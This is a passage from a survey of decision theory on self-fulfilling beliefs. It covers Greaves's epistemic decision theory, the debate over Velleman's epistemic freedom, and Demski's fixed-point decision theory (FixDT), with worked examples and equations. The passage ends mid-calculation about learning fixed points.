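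### Choosing credences as if they were acts

Greaves investigated whether decision theory could explain which credences are rational. In an epistemic decision theory, the options are credences, and the utility of each is its accuracy. The evidential version calculates a credence's expected accuracy conditional on the agent having it. The causal version holds fixed whatever the agent's credence does not influence. Bob's and Alice's credences influence what happens to them, so both versions give the errors in the table.

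The causal and evidential versions differ when a credence is evidence about the truth but doesn't affect it. Dana wonders whether she is arrogant, and thinks that people who are sure of their own modesty tend not to be modest. Conditional on her having credence x that she is arrogant, the probability that she is arrogant is 1 − x, but her credence doesn't make her arrogant or modest. The evidential version applies to her exactly as it does to Alice, and recommends 0.5.

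The causal version uses her present credence, q, to assess every credence she might adopt. The expected error of adopting x is q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x², which is lowest when x equals q, so on this theory she should keep whatever credence she starts with. But if that credence is 0.2, having it is evidence that she is arrogant with probability 0.8. Once she takes this into account, the credence with the lowest expected error is 0.8, but having that credence is evidence that the probability is 0.2. This is the same instability as in Death in Damascus, and only a credence of 0.5 is stable. Greaves found that a variant of the causal theory handles most of the cases well, including this one.

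The evidential version gives a much worse answer in another case. Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague embezzled money. The colleague predicted how confident she would be of his guilt. For simplicity, suppose his prediction is perfect. If he predicted she would be certain of his guilt, he scrambled some files, so that each of ten claims in them is now as likely to be false as true. If he predicted she would be certain of his innocence, he left the files alone, and all ten claims are true. Charlie has now read the files.

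If she is certain of his guilt, she is right about that, but her best credence in each of the ten claims is 0.5, for a total error of 2.5. If she is certain of his innocence, she has an error of 1 about his guilt and none about the files. Under the evidential version, she should therefore be certain that he is innocent, despite conclusive evidence that he isn't. The causal version avoids this because the files are already scrambled or intact, and denying his guilt would only add an error.

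But the causal version also fails if the belief really does influence the outcome. Emily is in a garden and can plainly see a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out to play. If she is certain that no child is there, all ten will come out. Her total error is 2.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, as it was for Charlie. This time her credence causes the difference, so on both versions she should be certain that no child is there. Greaves concluded that no epistemic decision theory seemed able to match our intuitive judgements about cases like this.

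Emily's credences would end up more accurate overall, but she has no evidence that the child isn't there. Antill (2018), in *Epistemic freedom revisited*, helps to explain what is wrong by distinguishing the aim of acquiring a true belief from the aim of believing what is true. The two usually go together, because we acquire a true belief about the weather by finding out what the weather is like. Epistemic decision theory is based only on the first aim, and Emily can serve that aim by ignoring what she sees.

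Bob's case is less clear, because he needn't ignore any evidence. If he becomes certain that he will clear the chasm, he will be right. Philosophers have discussed whether this makes such a belief permissible, mainly in connection with people's beliefs about their own actions.

### Velleman's licence

David Velleman (1989) argues in *Epistemic freedom* that people are often free to affirm any of several incompatible propositions with no risk of being wrong. He calls this epistemic freedom. For example, a diner who tells the waiter that she will have the salad will have the salad, but she would have had soup if she had said soup, so either statement would have been true.

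Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, sets out the argument using the example of Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading and has some desire to do each. According to Velleman, she also has a standing, perhaps unconscious, desire to know what she is doing as she begins to do it. She can satisfy this desire by acting as she expects to act. If she comes to believe that she will stay up, the extra motivation may be enough to keep her up, and the same goes for believing that she will go to bed. If she also knows that each belief would make itself true, Velleman thinks she is entitled to form either, and that deciding consists in forming one of them.

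On Velleman's view, an agent's evidence about what she will do doesn't restrict her, even if it is conclusive. He adapts an example from Elizabeth Anscombe in which a doctor tells a patient where the nurse will take him, and the nurse does whatever the doctor says. Suppose the doctor's total evidence proves that the patient will go to the operating theatre. That evidence includes the fact that the nurse will follow his word, so he would still have been right if he had said that the patient was going back to the ward.

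Velleman thinks this explains why people feel free whether or not determinism is true. He relies on a contrast between causal and epistemic openness, which Holton quotes in *Free Will XV*. The future is causally open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature don't necessitate any particular future. It is epistemically open if they don't necessitate any particular description of the future as the only correct one. Velleman claims that our future is epistemically open and that we mistake this for causal openness.

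Joyce and Ismael defend a variant in which Tamsin's belief is about her decision rather than about going to bed. Believing that she decides to go to bed is itself deciding to, much as saying "I promise" is promising. Her belief can therefore be true without causing anything, so this version doesn't have to assume that she desires self-knowledge.

If either version is right, the self-consistent-belief account of control is correct at least for a person's own actions. Tamsin controls when she goes to bed by settling on one of two expectations, each of which would be accurate if she had it. She must also have reason to think that the expectation would make itself true. If she is tied to her armchair, for example, she can't get herself to bed by expecting to go.

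### Evidence she has and evidence she would have

Fernandes, following Paul Grice, Rae Langton and Kieran Setiya, objects that Velleman confuses two kinds of justification. Once Tamsin believes that she will go to bed, she has good evidence that she will, because she knows what effect that belief has on her. Before she forms the belief, she knows only that she would have this evidence if she formed it. A person's justification for forming a belief depends on the evidence she already has, not on the evidence she would have if she formed it.

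Fernandes illustrates this with a child, Carlo, who is wondering what Santa will bring him. In past years he has received whatever he believed he would, because his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. If he believes he will get a toy bear, he will get one, and the same goes for other toys. Yet it seems he can't justifiably conclude that he will get a bear just because he would like one. Fernandes thinks this is still true after Carlo learns what his mother does.

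Velleman's defenders could reply that Carlo, once he knows how the presents arrive, is in effect placing an order. This reply has some merit, but if he is placing an order, he is choosing a present because he wants a bear. Wanting a bear is an excellent reason to ask for one, but it isn't evidence that one is coming, at least until he has asked.

*Epistemic freedom revisited* makes a similar point. Suppose a benefactor will give you a million dollars if and only if you believe that you will be a millionaire. You know that you will be right whatever you believe, but this doesn't tell you whether you will be a millionaire, which is the question your belief is supposed to answer. The prospect of being right supports believing no more than it supports disbelieving. In arithmetic, by contrast, you would be right to believe that two and two make four and wrong to deny it.

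A hungry man who has to choose between two equally good dates can simply pick one, but beliefs don't seem to allow this. Both acts can be permissible because a sufficient reason for an act only has to show that the act is good enough, and two incompatible acts can both be good enough. A sufficient reason for a belief has to show that the belief is true, and no set of reasons could show that a proposition and its negation are both true. This seems the most persuasive part of the case against Velleman. It doesn't depend on any particular account of how minds work, but it does assume that reasons for belief must bear on truth, which some philosophers, including a few who side with Velleman, reject.

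Even if Tamsin were entitled to form either belief, she would also have to be psychologically able to form it. Fernandes describes a man, Raamy, who always acts as he expects to. If he believed that he would swim into a river full of crocodiles, he would do it. But he is so frightened of crocodiles that he can't form the belief, and he knows that he can't. He doesn't feel free to swim, even though the belief would make itself true. So something other than making themselves true has to make Tamsin's two beliefs available to her, and Fernandes argues that Velleman assumes, without saying so, that people can believe at will. If they could, that ability alone would explain their sense of freedom.

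Fernandes thinks a different explanation of the feeling of freedom, suggested by work of Isaac Levi and Tomis Kapitan, is more promising. On this account, Tamsin feels free partly because she doesn't yet know what she will decide. Her evidence leaves both options open, so she never has to form a belief that goes against it. This is close to Taylor's view that an agent has options only while she doesn't know what she will do.

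### Good outcomes as reasons to believe

Antill rejects believing at will but thinks Bob may still be entitled to his confidence. In an earlier work, *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief* (2016), Antill argues that when a belief would make itself true, we ought to believe whatever would be best if it were true. On this view, a hungry child whose mother feeds her when she expects food ought to expect it.

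This sounds like wishful thinking, but Antill defends it by distinguishing pragmatic reasons from optimistic ones. A pragmatic reason shows that it would be good to have a belief. If somebody offered Bob $1,000 to believe that he would fall, he would have a pragmatic reason to believe it. An optimistic reason shows that it would be good for the belief to be true, as it would be good for Bob to reach the other side. Antill agrees that pragmatic reasons can't justify a belief. Optimistic reasons can't either in ordinary cases, since the fact that a dry day would be pleasant isn't evidence that the day will be dry. But Antill thinks that if Bob sees that the outcome depends on what he concludes, he can decide the outcome. He can then conclude that he will land safely because that is the outcome he has most reason to bring about.

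The proposal breaks the tie that accuracy alone left between certainty of landing and certainty of falling. It also explains why Bob differs from a wishful thinker, whose wishes have no effect on the facts. But it works only if Bob's judgement that landing would be good can produce the confidence he needs. Most people at the edge of a chasm already judge that landing would be good, and many of them are terrified. If that judgement has no effect on Bob's credence, he can't decide whether he lands by thinking about it, even though a different credence would have changed his chances.

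### Believing, predicting and intending

Bob's confidence that he will clear the chasm is also different from an intention to clear it. He might intend to clear it, and jump as hard as he can, with a credence of only 0.2 that he will succeed. Or he might have a credence of 0.9 that he would clear it if he tried, but have no intention of trying. Similarly, the insomniac may know that her expectation of lying awake keeps her awake, but she doesn't intend to lie awake. Velleman can exclude her by requiring that a decision come from the agent's desires. But as Fernandes points out in reply to a similar move, coming from a desire does nothing to justify a belief.

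Beliefs and intentions differ in what counts as a mistake. Antill uses Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list includes butter and he comes home with margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and changing the list won't correct it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the notes. The shopping list resembles an intention, and the notes resemble a belief.

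Some philosophers have inferred that a belief can't make itself true, since a belief is supposed to follow the facts. Antill replies that this confuses two kinds of dependence. Bob's belief may help to cause his landing, but the belief is still correct only if he lands. Similarly, if the shopper could read the detective's notes and tended to buy what they listed, an entry that didn't match the shopping would still be an error.

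Predictions and decisions also differ in the reasons behind them. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, compares predicting that you will lose a match with deciding to throw it. Both leave you expecting to lose. You predict by asking whether you will lose and answering with evidence, such as your opponent's superior serve. You decide by asking whether to lose and answering with whatever seems to you to count in favour of losing, such as a bribe. Hieronymi thinks this difference explains why believing at will is impossible and not merely irrational. If you settled a question by considering what would be worth bringing about, you would have formed an intention, not a belief.

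Predicting that you will make a decision, however confidently, is not the same as making it. In Hieronymi's example, neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you that at lunchtime they will make you decide to go for a walk. You believe them, so you expect to decide to walk, but you haven't decided yet. When you do, it will be for a reason such as the sunshine or your stiff legs.

This example also counts against the view that people feel free because they don't know what they will do. You can be certain that you will decide to walk and then sensibly decide to. Or suppose a close friend assures you that you will adopt a child and that you will come to see the reasons for it. You trust her completely, though you don't see the reasons yet. As you think them through and come to agree, you don't have to set her prediction aside, and if anything you become more impressed by how well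 she knows you. A defender of the ignorance view can reply that most such confidence falls short of certainty and so leaves the other option barely open, but this reply is weaker in the case of the neuroscientists, whose success you don't doubt at all.

According to Hieronymi, a question is yours to decide because its answer depends on your deciding, however sure you are of that answer. An outcome can also be uncertain without being yours to decide. If you have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal, and nothing you do will affect that chance, you can only plan around it.

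That leaves Velleman with a more modest claim. Holton asks whether the idea of epistemic freedom could be restated for people who doubt that intentions are beliefs, and it can. Tamsin knows that whether she decides to read or to sleep, she will be right to believe that she will do what she has decided. Everyone in the dispute can accept this. Her decision then gives her the evidence for her belief, and she makes the decision for ordinary reasons, such as how good the book is. The forum post *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?* makes a related complaint, that a belief about going to the beach can settle whether someone goes only if beliefs come before decisions.

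Agents still have to use evidence about themselves when they decide. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, describe the difficulty as how to use this evidence without turning the decision into an estimate of what one will do. The problem is acute for Bob, because his evidence about his chance of clearing the chasm is his own credence. If he arrives at the edge with a credence of 0.3, his chance is 0.3, and he has no evidence that he ought to be more confident. He can decide whether to jump, but he can also walk away and practise on narrower gaps until his confidence grows.

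## Control as choosing a self-consistent belief

Bob's credence of 0.3 that he can clear the chasm is accurate, but a credence of 1 would be just as accurate and would get him across. In *FixDT* (2023), Demski sketches a decision theory for agents in this position. He points out that an agent who begins with fixed credences has no choice about them, so she either happens to have one that lets her succeed or she doesn't. His theory therefore starts from her view of how the world would respond to each credence she might hold.

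FixDT stands for "fixed-point decision theory", a name Scott Garrabrant came up with. Demski credits the ideas, in rough order of priority, to Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, himself, Daniel Herrmann, TJ, Sahil and Martin Soto.

### A motor that reads a credence

In Demski's main example, a robot has a motor whose controller reads the robot's credence that the motor will run. A belief map takes each credence the robot might hold to the probability that would be accurate if the robot held it. If the controller runs the motor with exactly the probability the robot assigns, the map is f(p) = p, as it is for Bob. If the controller runs the motor whenever the credence is above 3/4, the map returns 1 above 3/4 and 0 elsewhere, so the self-consistent credences are 0 and 1. The robot's beliefs don't affect whether it rains, so the map for rain returns the same number, say 0.6, for every credence. Ordinary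 credences are the special case in which the map is constant.

A more interesting controller makes three independent draws, each of which comes up "run" with probability p, and follows the majority. The motor runs if two or three of the draws come up "run":

f(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

| Credence that the motor will run | Probability that it runs |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 |
| 0.25 | 0.156 |
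| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.844 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 |
| 1 | 1 |

A self-consistent credence is a fixed point of the map, a value the map returns unchanged. The difference f(p) − p factorises as p(2p − 1)(1 − p), so the only fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1.

FixDT's epistemic constraint allows the agent to hold only a belief that is a fixed point of her map. Its instrumental constraint requires her to hold the fixed point with the highest expected utility. In general, p is a probability distribution over everything she has a view about. If b is her map and U her utility, she chooses p to maximise E[U], calculated with p itself, subject to b(p) = p.

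Suppose the robot assigns a value of 10 to the motor running and 0 to it staying off. The three fixed points are worth 0, 5 and 10, so the robot adopts a credence of 1 and the motor runs. If it preferred the motor off, it would adopt a credence of 0. It may not adopt 0.9, because the motor would then run 97.2% of the time and the credence would be too low.

The constraints handle Greaves's cases well. Every credence satisfies the epistemic constraint for Bob, and the instrumental constraint selects a credence of 1. Sylvester Kollin, commenting on Demski's post, notes that one of Greaves's own theories also permits Bob any credence, and suggests seeing the instrumental constraint as a tie-breaker. Alice must have a credence of 0.5 however much she wants her promotion. If her boss is less hostile, her credence must be 2/3, and she may not lower it to 0.625 to reduce her expected error. Emily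 can no longer improve her average by denying that there is a child in front of her. The child is there whatever she believes, so her map returns 1 for that proposition and she must believe it.

### Whether there is anything to believe

Some maps have no fixed point. Demski's example is the sentence "your credence in this sentence is below 1/2". If the agent's credence is below 1/2, the sentence is true and her credence should have been 1. If her credence is 1/2 or more, the sentence is false and her credence should have been 0. A contrary controller would produce the same map for a motor by running it when the robot's credence that it will run is below 1/2 and leaving it off otherwise. A robot connected to this controller can't satisfy the epistemic constraint.

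The jump at 1/2 causes the trouble, so Demski requires the map to be continuous, meaning that the probability it returns never jumps as the credence changes. For a single proposition, this guarantees a credence that the map returns unchanged. If f(p) is the probability the map returns at credence p, then f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Since the difference never jumps, it must equal 0 for some p.

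Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to many propositions at once, because it guarantees a fixed point for any continuous function from a compact, convex set to itself. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, as the set of all probability distributions does. With finitely many possibilities, a set is compact if it is bounded and contains its limits. Without compactness, there may be no fixed point. Suppose an agent refuses on principle to be certain of anything, so her credences must lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the motor runs with half the probability she assigns to its running. The only fixed point is 0, which her principle excludes.

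Continuity and compactness also ensure that she can satisfy the instrumental constraint. They make the set of fixed points compact, so if expected utility varies continuously with p, it reaches a maximum on that set, although several fixed points may tie.

Demski argues that an agent's map should be continuous even if the controller she faces is not, because the map represents how she forms her beliefs, not the objective truth about how the world responds, and continuity reflects a limit on her self-knowledge. Suppose the robot replaces the contrary controller's jump with a steep slope, so that its map returns 1 up to a credence of 0.49 and then falls in a straight line to 0 at 0.51. The only fixed point is 0.5. But at exactly 0.5 the actual controller leaves the motor off every time, so the robot's credence satisfies the epistemic constraint and is still wrong. Demski's argument works better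 if the controller reads the credence with a little random error, because the motor then runs about half the time when the credence is 0.5, and the true map has a slope instead of a jump.

Another solution, which Demski mentions only briefly, is to let the map return a set of probabilities instead of a single one. At the jump, the contrary controller's map would return everything from 0 to 1. That set includes the credence 1/2, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees in general that some credence belongs to the set the map returns for it.

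These theorems show that a fixed point exists but don't give the agent a way to find it. If Alice starts with a credence of 0.9 and keeps replacing it with the probability her map returns, she alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 and never reaches the fixed point at 0.5. Kollin asked Demski whether an agent literally "settles on" a fixed point, given that she might not reach one by deliberating. Demski replied that she may use exhaustive search or any other procedure that is guaranteed to find one. He doesn't want to require a map on which repeated adjustment always converges, because the conditions that ensure convergence often leave only one fixed point, and then the agent has nothing to choose.

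The robot with the contrary controller is in that position once the map has a slope. Its motor responds to every credence the robot could hold, and more sharply than Bob's legs respond to his, but only one of those credences is a fixed point. On the self-consistent-belief reading, an agent controls exactly what differs between her fixed points, so this robot doesn't control its motor.

### Options without a list

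An agent who has chosen her credences would normally still have to choose an act, and Demski finds it inelegant to require two decisions. Connecting the motor to the credence removes the second decision, because the robot has nothing further to do once it adopts a credence of 1. An action is then any part of the world that responds to the agent's credences. Demski says that choosing to type certain words is no different in kind from a general's choosing where to station troops. His fingers respond to what he expects them to type, just as the troops respond to where the general expects them to go.

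He treats observation similarly. Part of an agent's map can adjust her credences to match what she observes. If that part has enough weight relative to the rest, its effect is close to ordinary updating on evidence. The theory therefore needs no separate categories of input and output.

FixDT differs from the theories in the earlier sections because it uses the map to determine what the agent controls. Savage needed a set of acts, and Jeffrey needed to know which propositions were in the agent's power. According to Huttegger, standard decision theory in economics gives probabilities to states of the world but not to acts. FixDT gives probabilities to everything, including acts.

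In the blueberry shrub example, your credence that the berries are poisonous is 0.8, and the map returns 0.8 for that proposition whatever you believe. Suppose your credence that you will eat a berry makes itself true when it is 0 or 1. There are then two fixed points. In one, you are certain that you won't eat anything, which is worth 0. In the other, you are certain that you will eat a berry and 80% sure that it will poison you, which is worth −79.8. Being certain that you will eat a blueberry is not a fixed point, because you would also have to be certain that the berries are not poisonous, and the map still returns 0.8 for poison. This excludes the problematic option "I eat a blueberry" without a separate condition such as Schwarz's Ability.

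In FixDT, the number the controller reads seems to be a credence, though an unusually influential one, because it has to match how often the motor runs and the robot has to use the same number to predict things like how hot the motor will get or how long the battery will last. If the robot used a different number for those predictions, one might fairly object that the controller's number was only a command that Demski had relabelled as a belief. It would then be an ordinary output, and we would be back to a theory with actions.

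A realistic map would combine many pieces of partial knowledge. Demski proposes building it as a weighted average of simpler maps. Suppose one map contains only the knowledge that the probability of rain is 0.2, and another only the knowledge that a match will be cancelled if and only if it rains. The first map takes any credences and changes the probability of rain to 0.2, altering the rest as little as possible. The second conditions the credences on that link. Demski says the average of two such maps enforces both constraints, whatever their weights, because its only fixed points satisfy both.

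However, with equal weights, the average has another fixed point, at which the agent is 90% sure of a dry day with a match and 10% sure of a wet day with a match. The first map raises the 10% to 20%, the second lowers it to zero, and the average is 10% again. These credences get the probability of rain wrong and do not reflect the link. They persist because neither map can restore a possibility that has a credence of 0, here a wet day with no match. An agent who badly wants the match to go ahead would prefer this fixed point, since she would be certain of a match instead of 80% sure of one. By following the instrumental constraint, she would fall into the wishful thinking that the epistemic constraint was supposed to prevent. The method of combining maps therefore needs some repair before an agent can safely choose among the resulting fixed points.

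### Newcomb's problem inside the map

The choice of map matters a great deal in Newcomb's problem. The maps below are illustrations and are not taken from Demski. Let x be the agent's credence that she will take only the opaque box, and suppose that she does so with probability x. Every value of x is then self-consistent with respect to her own act.

On one map, the correlation between act and prediction holds whatever x is, so the probability that the box is full is 0.99 given that she takes one box and 0.01 given that she takes both. On the other, the probability that the box is full is some fixed number q, whatever her credence or act.

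| | Expected payoff at x = 1 (one box) | Expected payoff at x = 0 (both boxes) | Selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The map carries the correlation | $990,000 | $11,000 | one box |
| The box does not respond | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | both boxes |

The payoffs are the same as those in the evidential and causal formulas. Under FixDT, the agent chooses the best self-consistent belief, but to know which beliefs are self-consistent and what each is worth, she must already have decided whether the contents of the box vary with her choice.

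Requiring accurate beliefs does not settle which map is right. Suppose the two-boxer's map sets q at 0.5. She takes both boxes and expects $501,000, but people who do this get $11,000 on average, so her credence that the box is full is badly wrong. If she foresees that she will take both boxes, she can correct this by setting q at 0.01. Taking both is then worth $11,000 and taking one $10,000, so she still takes both, and her credence is now as accurate as the one-boxer's credence of 0.99. Both have accurate beliefs about what happens, and their maps differ only about what would have happened at a credence neither of them adopts.

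Demski offers two ways of understanding what makes a map true, and they give different results here. A frequentist can think of the map as a calibration function, which takes 90% to 80% if the events a forecaster calls 90% likely occur 80% of the time. In FixDT, however, the events may react to the forecast, so changing it to 80% might change how often they occur. To estimate the map for Newcomb's problem, one would look at many agents with each value of x and record how often their boxes were full. These records would support the map that includes the correlation between x and the contents of the box. A causal theorist can instead take the map to describe what a credence causes. If someone directly changed the agent's x from 1 to 0 after the predictor had left, the contents would stay the same, so the true map would be the one in which they don't depend on x.

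Demski himself calls talk of a single true map metaphysically questionable, and says that many of the conclusions it supports could be defended more carefully in other ways. Both sides can still agree about some versions of the problem, such as one where the agent forms her credence before the predictor examines her and he fills the box according to what he finds. Her credence then causally affects the box's contents, so both sides should use the map that favours taking one box. Spohn's argument works in the same circumstances.

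### Death in Damascus again

In Death in Damascus, the causal theorist's deliberation settled at a credence of 0.4375 in going to Aleppo. Which self-consistent credence would serve her best if she could choose any of them?

As another illustration, suppose Death reads her credence and nothing else. If she has a credence of x that she will go, he waits in Aleppo with probability 0.1 + 0.8x, as before. She then goes with probability x, and whether she goes is independent of where he is, given x. It is as if she tossed a biased coin and Death knew the bias but not how the coin would land. Every x is self-consistent. She survives if she goes while Death is in Damascus or stays while he is in Aleppo, and she pays the fare of 0.1 if she goes:

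x(0.9 − 0.8x) + (1 − x)(0.1 + 0.8x) − 0.1x = 0.1 + 1.5x − 1.6x²

This is highest at x = 1.5/3.2 = 0.46875, where it is about 0.4516, compared with 0.45 at the causal resting point of 0.4375.

The small difference arises because deliberation looks for a credence at which neither act is better than the other, whereas FixDT compares what each credence would bring about. At 0.4375 she gains nothing by changing her mind if Death stays where he is, but changing her credence would also affect where he is. She stays in Damascus more often than she goes, so she benefits if he is more likely to wait in Aleppo, and raising her credence in going slightly has that effect. At 0.46875, the extra fare and the extra risk on the road cancel the benefit of raising it further.

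The answer also depends on how her body responds to her belief. If her body followed the majority of three draws, as the robot's motor does, the only self-consistent beliefs would be 0, 0.5 and 1. These are worth 0.1, 0.45 and 0 respectively, so she would choose 0.5.

With other maps, a different credence is best. In the original story, Death predicts the act itself, with 90% accuracy whichever city she ends up in. If the map includes this correlation, her chance of survival is 0.1 at every x, so a credence of x is worth 0.1 − 0.1x. She does best to be certain that she will stay, as evidential theory recommends. If Death's location doesn't depend on her and he is equally likely to be in either city, she should also be certain that she will stay, but that certainty is worth 0.5.

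| How Death's location varies | Best credence in going | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With her act | 0 | 0.1 |
| With her credence only | 0.46875 | 0.4516 |
| With neither (even odds) | 0 | 0.5 |

In the middle case, the agent can benefit in a way that she couldn't under either standard formula. She can't outguess Death about which city to visit, but she can make herself hard to predict, which is worth about 0.35 more to her than being certain that she will stay. To get this benefit, she must leave her act to chance after she settles on her credence. If Death could also foresee the result of the draw, the first map would apply again.

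### Cooperating through linked beliefs

Demski also applies the theory to cooperation. If I believe your probability of cooperating is tied to mine, I can choose a fixed point at which we both probably cooperate. If I am right about the tie, you will do the same. He describes this as something like a probabilistic version of programs that cooperate by finding proofs about each other.

The two selfish copies can each send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000. If the agent's credence that she will cooperate is x, and her map gives the copy the same probability of cooperating, she expects $1,000,000 × x from the copy and $1,000 × (1 − x) from her own defection. The total is highest at x = 1, so she adopts that credence and cooperates. This holds whether the two acts always match or are separate draws with the same probability. That distinction changed the best credence in Damascus, but it makes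 no difference here because the two payoffs are added together. If her map instead fixes the copy's probability at c, she expects $1,000,000 × c + $1,000 × (1 − x), so she adopts x = 0 and defects.

FixDT therefore doesn't explain why the copy's choice should vary with hers. It needs that link as an input, just as functional decision theory needs its logical arrow. The programs that search for proofs have an advantage because they can work out from each other's source code that both will cooperate. Demski says his version is little better than what evidential theory already offers agents who believe their choices are correlated, and that nobody has shown for either theory that agents would learn to cooperate this way.

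It also requires both agents to have suitable maps. If her map contains the link and the other agent's doesn't, she cooperates, the other defects, and she gets nothing. She then learns that she was wrong to expect cooperation. If neither map contains the link, both agents defect and each gets $1,000, and their beliefs are accurate because both expected to defect.

### Who selects the fixed point?

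The robot's map permits credences of 0 and 1, so whether the robot controls the motor depends on how it comes to have one of them. The insomniac may also have two self-consistent expectations. If he is sure he will lie awake, he does, and if he were sure he would fall asleep, perhaps he would. But his desire to sleep, however strong, doesn't move him from the first expectation to the second. An agent can therefore have several self-consistent beliefs available without controlling which one she holds.

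In FixDT, unlike in the insomniac's case, the agent's utilities determine which fixed point she adopts. If the robot had preferred silence, it would have adopted a credence of 0 and the motor would have stayed off. Schwarz's hiker has much the same kind of control at the junction, where different desires would have led her the other way. The robot didn't choose its utilities or its map, but that matters only to someone who accepts the source requirement.

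But this defence places the control in the selection, which looks much like an ordinary decision because the agent has a set of alternatives, a value for each and a rule for picking the best. *Agents as webs of beliefs* (2026) accepts Demski's idea that actions are beliefs that make themselves true, but objects that his theory brings back the maximising step the idea had seemed to remove. The objection is also practical, because the agent has to find every self-consistent set of beliefs about everything before she can act.

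Its proposed alternative has no such step. Suppose a runner gives herself a 0.36 chance of winning a race if she trains this month and a 0.04 chance if she doesn't. Her credence that she will train is 0.25, and whatever credence she has in training is self-fulfilling. Her credence that she will win is therefore 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12. One suggestion is to represent her goal as an artificially high credence in winning, say 0.28, and let her other credences adjust. That could raise her credence in training to 0.75, but she should simply train. If the artificial credence were above 0.36, no credence in training could match it, so she would have to distort her beliefs about how training affects her chance of winning.

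*Agents as webs of beliefs* therefore replaces the fixed goal with a slight upward pull on her credence that she will win. Evidence keeps the figures of 0.36 and 0.04 almost unchanged. But nothing fixes her credence that she will train, because every value of it is self-fulfilling, so even a tiny pull can move it close to 1. She ends up where FixDT would have put her, without comparing fixed points.

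This works for the runner because nothing counteracts the upward pull on the credence. It can fail for the robot whose controller takes a majority of three draws. If the robot's credence is 0.1, the motor runs only 2.8% of the time, so the evidence pulls the credence down, and a tiny upward pull won't get it past 0.5. FixDT, by contrast, can jump straight to a credence of 1. *Agents as webs of beliefs* says that its agents may get stuck in this way, and tentatively suggests that they could escape by exploring hypothetical beliefs without interference from their actual ones. It also says that they seem to follow evidential decision theory, which is bad at keeping hypothetical and actual beliefs separate. For now, it seems hard for an agent to get the best result she could have had without comparing alternatives in some way.

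FixDT is more natural for the robot than for a person. The robot's designer can program the selection of a belief as a step, and nobody needs to ask whether the robot can believe at will. If Fernandes and Hieronymi are right about belief, Tamsin can't choose a credence about her bedtime on the basis of its expected utility. Velleman, as Holton summarises him, sees intentions as self-fulfilling beliefs. FixDT adds a rule for choosing between such beliefs based only on how good the results would be, which is how people normally choose between acts. The theory is therefore easiest to accept in Tamsin's case if she decides first, for ordinary reasons, and her credence follows.

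The fixed points could still be useful for describing her options. Fernandes notes that some accounts of epistemic freedom are meant to explain why people feel free, while Joyce and Levi mostly use the idea to say which options are rationally available to an agent. FixDT does the latter by excluding beliefs that would prove false if she held them and letting her choose among the rest.

FixDT lets the world react to the agent's credences, but Demski ends by raising the difficulty that the world might also react to her map. For example, a controller could read the robot's map as well as its credence, and disconnect the motor if the map represents the motor as obeying. The robot would then need a view about how the world responds to each map it might have, and a still more intrusive controller could react to that view. Demski leaves open whether anything can stop the regress.

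Even with an ordinary controller, the robot can select only from the fixed points of its own map. Suppose its map wrongly represents the motor as never running. The robot's only self-consistent belief is then a credence of 0 that the motor will run. The controller responds to that credence by leaving the motor off, so the belief comes true.

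## Learning what one controls

A robot whose map wrongly represents its motor as never running will never have a reason to revise that map. Its designer could write in the correct map, but that would be telling the robot what it controls, much like giving it a list of actions. Demski wants the robot to find out for itself that the motor responds to its credences, but in *FixDT* he explains why he doubts that it can.

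### The bank-run forecaster

Demski imagines a news network that forecasts bank runs, and whose forecasts can cause or prevent them. The network follows both of FixDT's constraints. It reports as accurately as it can, and if several reports would each be accurate once published, it chooses the one with the fewest runs. Even so, runs become more and more common. The network's analysts find that each week brings about 5% more runs than it forecast, whatever the forecast was.

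Suppose the network forecasts 100 runs and 105 occur. Its honest reporters forecast 105 for the following week, and about 110 occur. At this rate the number doubles in about 14 weeks. Each time the reporters raise the forecast to correct the last error, the higher forecast causes more runs, so it is too low again.

A forecast of zero runs would be accurate, since 5% more than zero is still zero, and it would also be the best forecast for the banks. But zero is a repelling fixed point, which means the map moves nearby values further from it, whereas it would move them closer to an attracting one. A network that forecast exactly zero could go on doing so, but if it allowed for even one run, correcting it to match the actual number of runs would raise its forecasts.

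The robot whose controller follows the majority of three draws has a repelling fixed point at 0.5 and attracting ones at 0 and 1. If we start with a credence of 0.55 that the motor will run and apply the map repeatedly, we get 0.575, 0.611, 0.664, 0.737 and 0.829. If we start at 0.45, we get 0.425, 0.389, 0.336, 0.263 and 0.171.

Demski thinks an agent can probably learn attracting fixed points but not repelling ones. When the robot's credence is 0.9, the motor runs 97.2% of the time, which supports any hypothesis that pulls the credence up towards 1. When its credence is 0.55, the motor runs 57.5% of the time, which counts against any hypothesis that pulls the credence back towards 0.5. The attracting fixed points are the ones the robot would want, but not the ones the network would want. Demski warns that, in general, attracting fixed points can be terrible and repelling ones wonderful.

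### Why a false hypothesis can survive

The robot observes only whether the motor runs, and only at the credence it actually holds. It therefore cannot learn the map by trying out each credence, reading off the probability that the true map returns, and fitting a curve to the results.

To make the task as easy as possible, Demski assumes that the true map is already among the robot's hypotheses. The robot's overall map is a weighted average of these hypotheses, and a hypothesis gains weight when it pulled the credence towards what then happened. His false hypothesis moves every credence halfway towards the bad fixed point. For a robot that wants its motor to run, that point is 0, so the false hypothesis maps each credence p to p/2.

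Let w be the weight of this rival. A credence is a fixed point of the robot's overall map if

(1 − w)(3p² − 2p³) + w × p/2 = p

One solution is p = 0. For any other, we can divide by p:

(1 − w)(3p − 2p²) + w/2 = 1

The expression 3p − 2p² has a maximum of 9/8, at p = 0.75. The equation therefore has a solution only if (1 − w) × 9/8 + w/2 is at least 1, which simplifies to w ≤ 0.2.

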